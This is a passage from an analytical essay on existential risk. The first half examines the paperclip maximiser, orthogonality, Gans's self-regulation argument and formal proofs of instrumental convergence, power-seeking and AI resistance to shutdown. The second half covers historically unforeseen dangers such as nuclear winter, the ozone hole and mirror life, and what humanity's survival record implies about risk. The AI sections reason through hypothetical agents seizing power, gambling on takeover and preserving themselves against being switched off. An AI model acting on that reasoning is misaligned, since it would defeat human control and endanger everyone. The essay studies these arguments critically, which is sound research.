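Yudkowsky uses another thought experiment to argue that something clever could devote itself to something pointless, which many people find hard to believe. A being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because all of this would help them make more. Their plans would work just as well if they wanted the paperclips for their own sake, so a machine that did want them that way could plan equally well.

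He also describes the machine's reasoning more mechanically. How many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most are both questions of fact. A system that keeps answering these questions and acting on the answers is a paperclip maximiser, and it never has to consider whether paperclips are worth making.

Knowing what people want doesn't change this. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. The AI knows they meant something else, but its goal is only to make them smile.

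The people in the thought experiment about the reward still have ordinary human values, which is why they want the reward. The experiment shows that skill at making paperclips doesn't depend on the motive, but it doesn't show that a mind valuing only paperclips could be equally skilled. Someone could also hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Yudkowsky thinks a mind could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips. The current LessWrong article also says that human values are unlikely to emerge on their own, but adds in a footnote that some form of moral realism might "hold in practice".

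The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. According to Harris, the physicist David Deutsch expects AIs to resemble human descendants, with values that grow out of present ones. The thesis doesn't contradict him. Yudkowsky himself says that some minds, including human ones, change their values as they become smarter. So the thesis, if true, means that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI safe, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is.

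### Gans's argument that the maximiser would hold back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) accepts the maximiser's strange goal but doubts that it would seek power. He starts from a model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The paperclip AI begins with no power and has to use resources to gain it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it is stronger than every human, and then takes everything.

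Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in power. This specialist would be stronger than its parent and would not care about paperclips. The parent would therefore face the same control problem that humans faced when they switched on the paperclip AI. It would expect to lose all its resources and make no paperclips, so it would leave the specialist switched off. It could still use AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they would have no power to take its resources. It would have to get any further resources through voluntary trade, and humans would be no worse off.

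The parent might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of serving its parent. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished its job, so it would keep gathering power with resources that the parent wanted for paperclips. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI that keeps working to make sure it has met its goal, and Gans's version has the same weaknesses. A parent that could write a reliable stopping point into the specialist's goal would have solved its control problem.

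A maximiser might also find it easier than humans do to control a stronger successor. People can't write down everything they value, but "as many paperclips as possible" is short, and Bostrom pointed out in a 2003 paper that artificial minds are easy to copy. The maximiser could give the successor its own goal, so the two would have no conflict of interest. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky defended a similar idea against Keith Henson, who argued that widely separated parts of one mind would become different individuals even if they shared goals. Yudkowsky did not think this would obviously make a friendly AI unstable. Gans's argument is stronger when the goal arose by accident in training, because the AI might not know its own goal well enough to pass it on.

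Gans acknowledges that his result depends on self-improvement creating a separate AI. If one AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, the danger remains. He leaves open which case is more realistic.

A further weakness, which he doesn't discuss, is that he treats the specialist's betrayal as certain, so the parent is choosing between some paperclips and none. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the specialist would stay loyal and hand over enough resources for 10²⁰ paperclips, the choice would be the one in the worked example, 10¹⁸ expected paperclips against 10⁶. An open-ended maximiser would then switch the specialist on. Humanity would lose whether or not the specialist stayed loyal, because a disloyal one would take everyone's resources along with its parent's.

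In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter version for general readers, Gans writes that the catastrophe might still happen if AIs could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". By the same arithmetic, an open-ended maximiser would need far less confidence. A more cautious AI, such as one with a capped goal, might well hold back as Gans predicts, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

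## What proofs about instrumental convergence establish

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why the paperclip maximiser seeks survival and resources even though nobody gave it those goals. The idea began as an informal argument, and researchers have since tried to prove versions of it.

### The informal claim

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomic theory rather than speculation about machine psychology, and concluded that nobody has to program a drive for survival into a machine. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the other drives he expected: self-improvement, keeping goals intact, acquiring resources and behaving like a rational economic agent. Omohundro thought these tendencies would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

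Bostrom stated this as a thesis in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list largely matches Omohundro's but adds technological progress.

The word "implying" links a claim about what would be useful to a claim about what agents will do. But a proof that power is useful does not show that an agent will seek it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail.

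### One outcome against a choice of three

A small example contains most of the mathematics. An agent has two options. The fixed option leads to outcome A, and the open option lets the agent choose among outcomes B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats its utilities as random, with no two equal and every way of assigning them to the outcomes equally likely.

Four different utilities can be assigned to outcomes A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the highest utility in 6 of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. If all 24 are equally likely, the probability that a choice among B, C and D is better than A alone is 18/24, or 3/4. When the open option offers n outcomes instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1).

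The agent wants a particular outcome, and the option that leaves more outcomes open is more likely to include it. The agent can therefore prefer that option without valuing freedom for its own sake.

So far the open option costs nothing and always works. Suppose instead that each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that trying for the open option succeeds with probability q and otherwise gives the agent a utility of 0. The probability that the attempt is worth making is then

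P = ¾ × q

Half of all random agents would try if the chance of success were two-thirds, but fewer than one in a hundred would try at a 1 per cent chance. The paperclip maximiser accepted the 1 per cent chance in the earlier example because success was worth a hundred trillion times as much as the safe plan. Utilities picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 almost never differ by that factor, so the maximiser's willingness to take the risk comes from its open-ended goal rather than from convergence.

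### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version of the 3/4 result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning no other policy would earn it more reward.

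The theorems describe what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of "most". Each reward function belongs to a set containing every version made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every such set, at least as many versions count for it as against it. The 24 arrangements in the small example are one such set.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two separate regions, and the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one under different labels. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller region, swapping the rewards between that region and its copy produces a function that favours the larger one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. If the larger region also contains an extra option that would be best for some reward function, then more reward functions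 favour the larger region.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward after reaching it:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state where the agent can go on to settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

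In many models, being switched off is a dead end, so the results apply to shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but removing its usual score. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of long-run patterns of play. For most reward functions, a player who maximises average reward over time should avoid dying immediately.

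The proof treats shutdown like any other single state that a robot could stay in for ever. It implies just as strongly that the robot will tend not to spend its life idling at any particular spot in a room, because there are many other places it could end up.

Optimal behaviour also does not always lead to the state with more power. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first route is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

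Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Real agents usually can't observe everything relevant, and trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The 2019 paper also conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

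### When one position is more powerful than another

Reward that accumulates step by step is one particular kind of goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) allows any goal about the final outcome. His decision trees branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and they end in outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which is a list of the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

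Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and allows any pattern of likes and dislikes, except that the agent almost never finds all outcomes equally good. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that better serves that goal as the option that serves it less well. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the better-serving option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

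An agent has more power, for Tarsney, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Option X gives more power than option Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | more often than Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range, so X can improve on each in every direction | with probability 1 |
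| X offers more lotteries once someone relabels the outcomes | at least as often as Y |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range after relabelling | more often than Y |

Survival fits the simplest of these definitions. A destroyed agent can't act, so it has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce the range of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it.

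These results may look trivial, and Gallow had already complained that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his proofs also have consequences for risk-taking. If a random agent is certain to prefer a position, it will also accept some small risk to reach it. He concedes, though, that a real option almost never contains all the possibilities of its alternatives, since nearly every choice rules out some possibility.

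Relabelling makes more options comparable but gives a weaker guarantee. In the small example, swapping the labels A and B turns the fixed option into part of the open one. Tarsney's general guarantee for such cases is only "at least as often", because the agents who choose the extra lotteries may all be ones who would have chosen the open option anyway.

Some options can't be compared at all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them, after which the other three are equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, while a hard-to-please agent gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0. Their expected utilities are:

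| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are hard to please are more likely to choose the boost, while the others are more likely to choose the veto, so calling either option more powerful gives the wrong prediction for one group. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can always predict which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict this reliably, an observer has to know something about the agent's goals.

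The difficulty disappears if one option offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both kinds of agent can then get exactly what they want, so no other option can be better for either. An option that offers almost absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities.

The formula from the small example shows how much the odds of success still matter. With n outcomes within reach instead of three, it becomes

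P = q × n/(n + 1)

For large n this is close to q. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and failure is as bad as possible, about 1 per cent of random agents would gamble on a 1 per cent chance of near-absolute power, and about 90 per cent on a 90 per cent chance. Tarsney likewise expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. He thinks convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for anything close to such power.

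### What random desires favour

Gallow makes stricter assumptions and gets less alarming results. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random in the sense that how much she wants one possible world is independent of how much she wants another. He proves that in a one-off choice between any two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one would bring her a fortune and the other nothing. The 3/4 example is an exception only because the open option leads to a second choice.

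He does find three biases:

- Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results gives her an average of many random utilities, which is seldom the highest on offer. In one illustration with three actions, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- In many simple decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two results she now prefers, whereas new desires might make her pick the other.
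- She favours actions that lead to more choices later, as in the small example.

A bias towards more choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines offering Sia either a safe option that ends the game or a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. All else being equal, if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to prefer playing, because playing can lead to many more decisions.

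The biases can also conflict, since a plan with many later choices may leave more to chance. When asked about such a case in an online discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. A bias towards an outcome also needn't make that outcome likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

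Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because Sia's desires are random. Resources are useful mainly for goals of getting more of something, and random desires hardly ever include such a goal. If her desires for different worlds are unrelated, we can't infer that she would like three million paperclips even more than two million just because she prefers two million to one million. Goals that people can describe usually have more of a pattern.

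Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same criticism to both sides. Human intentions, training methods and technical limits will probably constrain the goals of future systems. So a subgoal could be useful for most possible goals but useless for the ones AI systems actually have, or the reverse.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI takeover often run together:

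1. **Goal Realization:** some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An AI that wanted both to make paperclips and to obey its operators would have a reason to stay on and a reason to let them switch it off.

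Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. At best, he says, it shows that an AI already set on disempowering humanity would resist being switched off. It doesn't explain why an AI would set out to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, which an AI could want in order to save the whales. Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each give way to any request from the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects more conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

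Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. If a sensible AI would treat these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

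The small example has the same weakness. If we divide outcome A into nine versions that differ only in which sheep the machine counts, and treat their utilities as random too, the fixed option becomes a choice among nine of the 12 outcomes. It is then better with probability 3/4, although nothing important has changed. A defender can reply that staying switched on allows a much greater variety of outcomes than any Dreamland, and that most goals would be sensitive to some of the differences. That is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about which differences matter to likely goals, which can't be derived from the theorem.

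Thorstad's last objection is that swapping rewards on paper doesn't show which goals training could easily have produced. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most swaps would make him a criminal of some kind, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some versions of the reward are more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

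Other philosophers doubt the informal argument itself. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers two kinds, one based on probability and one based on fit, and concludes that accepting either would weaken the case for existential danger.

The concern that an AI might try to preserve itself doesn't depend on theorems about random goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the informal argument, but adds that people might deliberately give an AI a drive to preserve itself. Some would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others might want a more humanlike companion.

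Tarsney defends a more modest role for convergence. He argues that if power-seeking is a default tendency, developers will find it hard to be sure before deployment that training has removed it. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but a theorem that gives an option better than even odds in an idealised choice doesn't show that a real AI would have similar odds of attacking humanity. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it isn't clear that aligning AI will be hard.

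### Whether a rational agent keeps its goal

Goal preservation gets the most support in Gallow's analysis, but Southan, Ward and Semler raise a separate objection to it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

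One example in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, as a critic simplifies it in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. On the paper's view, she is never irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and no longer cares about the wall on the second. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is necessary for getting one.

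The two sides mean different things by "having a goal". An agent that judges the future by its present values will press the button, but one that judges each moment by the values it will have then may not care. Another commenter observed, however, that the second kind of agent would want to give itself very easy goals. The co-author in the discussion accepted that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as being built to judge the future by their present values.

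The paperclip maximiser is defined as that kind of agent, so the timing problem does not undermine the story. The problem is still a reason not to assume that every intelligent machine would protect its goals in the same way.

### From most goals to paperclips

The proofs mainly support the fourth of the five assumptions behind the paperclip catastrophe, that wanting paperclips leads to wanting survival, a stable goal and resources. They support it only for an agent that meets the first assumption, that it plans consistently towards the outcomes it prefers. The proofs add little in the maximiser's case, because once its goal is known, informal reasoning is enough to show that it would want these things.

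The theorems matter more for an AI whose goal nobody knows, because they might show that it would behave like the maximiser anyway. They support this conclusion best when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power and little to lose by trying. The proofs don't establish that any AI will be in that position, which is the fifth assumption, because they take the agent's opportunities as given.

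The proofs also don't show that training will produce an open-ended goal, or one that gives human welfare no weight. Tarsney doesn't argue for the orthogonality thesis in his paper, and he notes that future agents might predictably have values that make them avoid power or use it harmlessly. To calculate how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover, researchers would need to know roughly how often training produces each kind of goal and what the AI would risk by trying. Gallow concludes that finding out which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any, will take careful empirical work.

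## Threats that nobody foresaw, and what humanity's survival shows

History gives a rough idea of how often people overlook real dangers, which proofs about ideal agents can't provide. The evidence comes from particular cases and from humanity's survival so far.

### The 1930 test

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially the ones that people create.

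They could not have listed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pathogens, since Ord dates the first genetic engineering to the 1960s. Scientists began to discuss artificial intelligence and its risks seriously only in the 1950s. Global warming is a partial exception. The idea goes back to 1896, but it didn't gain scientific support until the 1960s and wasn't widely recognised as a risk until the 1980s.

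Even leading experts could be wrong about what was coming. According to 80,000 Hours, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and within four years he was in charge of the world's first reactor.

Fiction writers had roughly described some of these dangers by 1930. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, and in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* robots wipe out almost all of humanity. But scientists had no good way to pick out these dangers from everything else in fiction. Governments had also agreed to ban germ warfare in 1925, so a list with an entry as broad as "diseases used as weapons" would arguably have covered engineered pathogens.

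The result also depends on the choice of year. By 1970 scientists had written about nuclear war, biological weapons, global warming and machines more intelligent than people, so a list from that year could have included most of what worries Ord now. That might mean that few new dangers remain to be discovered. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he saw no particular signs of this, but suggested that someone plot the dates of discovery to check.

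### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight for months or years. Scientists described it in 1982 and 1983, nearly forty years after the first atomic explosion, although governments had been studying the effects of nuclear weapons the whole time.

Strategists and researchers failed to foresee nuclear winter partly because of how they thought about fire. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to an American scientific study, describes a debate among strategists, lasting into the early 1960s, over whether to plan around blast or fire. They chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it. Researchers who did study the fires looked at burns and destroyed buildings but not at smoke.

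A few people came close to foreseeing nuclear winter. The US Weather Bureau thought in 1956 that dust from a nuclear war might conceivably start an ice age, but it did not publicise the study. Spencer Weart's history *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022) also mentions a 1970 book in which Paul and Anne Ehrlich speculated about smoke. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the effects on climate "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", but added that it couldn't rule out something more dramatic.

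The discovery came largely from people working on other things. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by raising dust that blocked the sun. Other scientists then wondered whether nuclear explosions could do the same. Meanwhile the chemist Paul Crutzen had been collecting smoke in Brazil to measure how much carbon dioxide came from burning forests. When he read the 1975 review, he worried that it had concentrated on dust and had not taken full account of smoke.

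Crutzen and John Birks published their calculations in June 1982. They showed that forest fires could produce huge amounts of dark smoke, but did not say whether the ground would get colder or warmer (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*). In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three others calculated that burning cities would produce even more smoke than forests, that soot would rise into the stratosphere, and that the cold would be severe. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter".

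Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. By the mid-1980s some were predicting a milder "nuclear fall". Robock and colleagues, who themselves research nuclear winter, report that newer models with 150 million tonnes of soot produce freezing summers over much of the Northern Hemisphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is more cautious. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have. The announcement of a 2026 lecture by Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, gives estimates of deaths ranging from none to everyone on Earth (CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026)).

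Nuclear winter was only partly an unidentified risk, because people had feared since 1945 that nuclear war might end civilisation but did not know about one of the most plausible ways it could. Ord thinks they were right to worry anyway. Nuclear winter is a better example of how experts can study a danger for decades and miss what may be its deadliest effect.

### The ozone hole

The ozone hole fits the definition of an unidentified risk better, because nobody had thought CFCs, the gases responsible, were dangerous. Engineers at General Motors developed them in 1928 to replace the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs are neither, and they hardly react with anything.

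CFCs turned out to be harmful because they are so stable. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the open air in the early 1970s, using a very sensitive instrument he had invented. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked where CFCs eventually go. In 1974 they worked out that the gases would destroy ozone, a danger nobody had noticed in the 46 years since CFCs were invented.

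Molina and Rowland's theory implied a gradual loss of ozone, so the Antarctic hole was a second surprise. Researchers from the British Antarctic Survey found it with a ground instrument at Halley Bay, where they had been taking measurements since the 1950s. By 1984 springtime ozone there had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had also picked up the low values, but its data-processing software flagged them as probable errors. Researchers later found that reactions on the surface of polar clouds, which the models had left out, were speeding up the destruction.

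Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, two years after the British team published its results, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that the world had been lucky. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole could have formed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

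That would have been a global disaster, though it's much less clear that it would have been an existential one. The real ozone hole certainly wasn't, but it shows that something people chose because it was safe can have a dangerous side effect that nobody suspects for decades.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop it.

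People had raised this worry long before it attracted much attention. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes a 1992 letter to the journal *Science* warning that anyone planning to make mirror life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started". A magazine article made a similar point in 2010. Even so, the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

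In December 2024 a group of 38 researchers from ten countries set out the dangers of mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. The biologists Jack Szostak and John Glass chaired the group. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some members had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. The group estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and argued that, on present knowledge, nobody should make them. It wanted research on mirror-image molecules for medicines to continue.

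Some of the group then formed the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. At its request, the US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. Participants disagreed about how dangerous mirror organisms would be, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) notes that significant evidence for judging the threat is missing. United Nations University reports that scientific advisers to the United Nations have since called for international "red lines", and the Carnegie Endowment has convened a group to recommend policies for preventing mirror life. In July 2026 Ireland knew of no team trying to create it. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists might now be able to detect it.

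The Fund requested the American workshop and provides staff support for the Carnegie group, so all this activity is weaker evidence of widespread independent agreement than it seems. Mirror life could still turn out to be a false alarm.

Thirty-two years passed between the letter and the large public warning. For most of that time the danger had already been identified, and anyone could have read about it in a leading journal. In 2024, people who knew how one might build such an organism finally examined the question together with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists.

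### Cryptographers and insurers

Smaller surprises are much more common. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell how long the weaknesses had gone unnoticed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the discovery is not an existential risk. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American encryption standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, so preparing for that foreseen danger also helped with this unforeseen one.

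Insurers are useful to study because they lose money when they overlook a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) looks at how they have priced catastrophes. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. Earlier attacks had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had hardly reacted. The 2001 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport, relative to the amount insured, rose more than 275-fold.

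Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers also took unexpected losses because criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

By contrast, insurers have estimated the risk of nuclear power well, even though serious accidents are rare. Their premiums around 1981 implied one case of serious reactor damage in every 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

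Trout concludes that insurers price the risks they recognise competently but fail badly with ones they haven't thought of. This is plausible, but close to true by definition. Trout counts the 2001 attacks as an "unknown unknown" largely because insurers had failed to price them, although terrorism was not new. The finding is also convenient for him, since he works for a company that insures AI and argues that AI developers should have to buy insurance. The cases do show that a danger can be well known in general and still be missing from the calculations of the people it will hurt.

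### What the surprises leave out

The cases so far are a biased sample. I chose them because they were surprises, so they don't show how many dangers people foresaw correctly.

Histories of science often feature unforeseen dangers, such as nuclear winter and the ozone hole, because dangers that experts predicted in time and dealt with make much duller stories.

People also tend to leave false alarms out of the count. In 1969 the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* about polywater, which some chemists believed was a new and more stable form of water. He feared that a sample might turn the oceans into polywater and leave Earth as lifeless as Venus. Within a few years, chemists had shown that polywater was ordinary water with impurities. The wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere was another false alarm.

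Chemists missed the effect of CFCs for 46 years, and no number of false alarms changes that. But the share of alarms that prove false affects how seriously people should take a new one. If ten alarms turn out like polywater for every one that turns out like CFCs, a typical new danger deserves much less concern than the famous cases suggest. Nobody has a complete enough list of alarms to work out the real ratio.

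The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits any hazard that people still haven't noticed.

None of the surprises ended civilisation, which is somewhat reassuring, but as with inventions drawn from the urn, a clean record is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the past century brought 20 unforeseen hazards on the scale of the ozone hole (an invented number). If each independently had a 14 per cent chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

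### The survival record

For natural hazards the record is far longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to estimate how high the total risk from nature could be. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, call it r, then the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, is

P = (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

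If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving to the present. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Because humanity did survive, higher estimates of the risk are less plausible.

The 10 per cent is the chance of surviving if the risk is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose someone starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 87,000 or practically zero. Survival is ten times as likely in the second case, so after taking humanity's survival into account, they should think there is about a 9 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in 87,000.

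Going further back gives lower limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This calculation doesn't require identifying any particular hazard. If some undiscovered kind of stellar explosion threatens life on Earth, it also threatened people 100,000 years ago, and their survival is evidence that the risk is low. The limit applies to all natural causes added together, so the risk from unidentified ones can't exceed it. Even the figure of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to only about 0.1 per cent a century. This is a rare case in which part of the catch-all category can be quantified from evidence.

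The limit depends on the hazards staying the same or weakening. A natural disease can spread faster now that people fly, and someone might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limit is still informative in such cases. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to make it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

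The calculation also covers only extinction, but existential risks include permanent collapse. A severe solar storm would have done little harm to people without electricity, so their survival is poor evidence of what such a storm would do to a society that depends on power grids.

The calculation gives almost no information about the risks of new technology, and none about a technology invented next year, which has no survival record. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and the same formula gives a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long if the annual risk of extinction is 2.8 per cent. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a century. So the survival record can't rule out even a risk from nuclear weapons so high that hardly anyone would consider it plausible.

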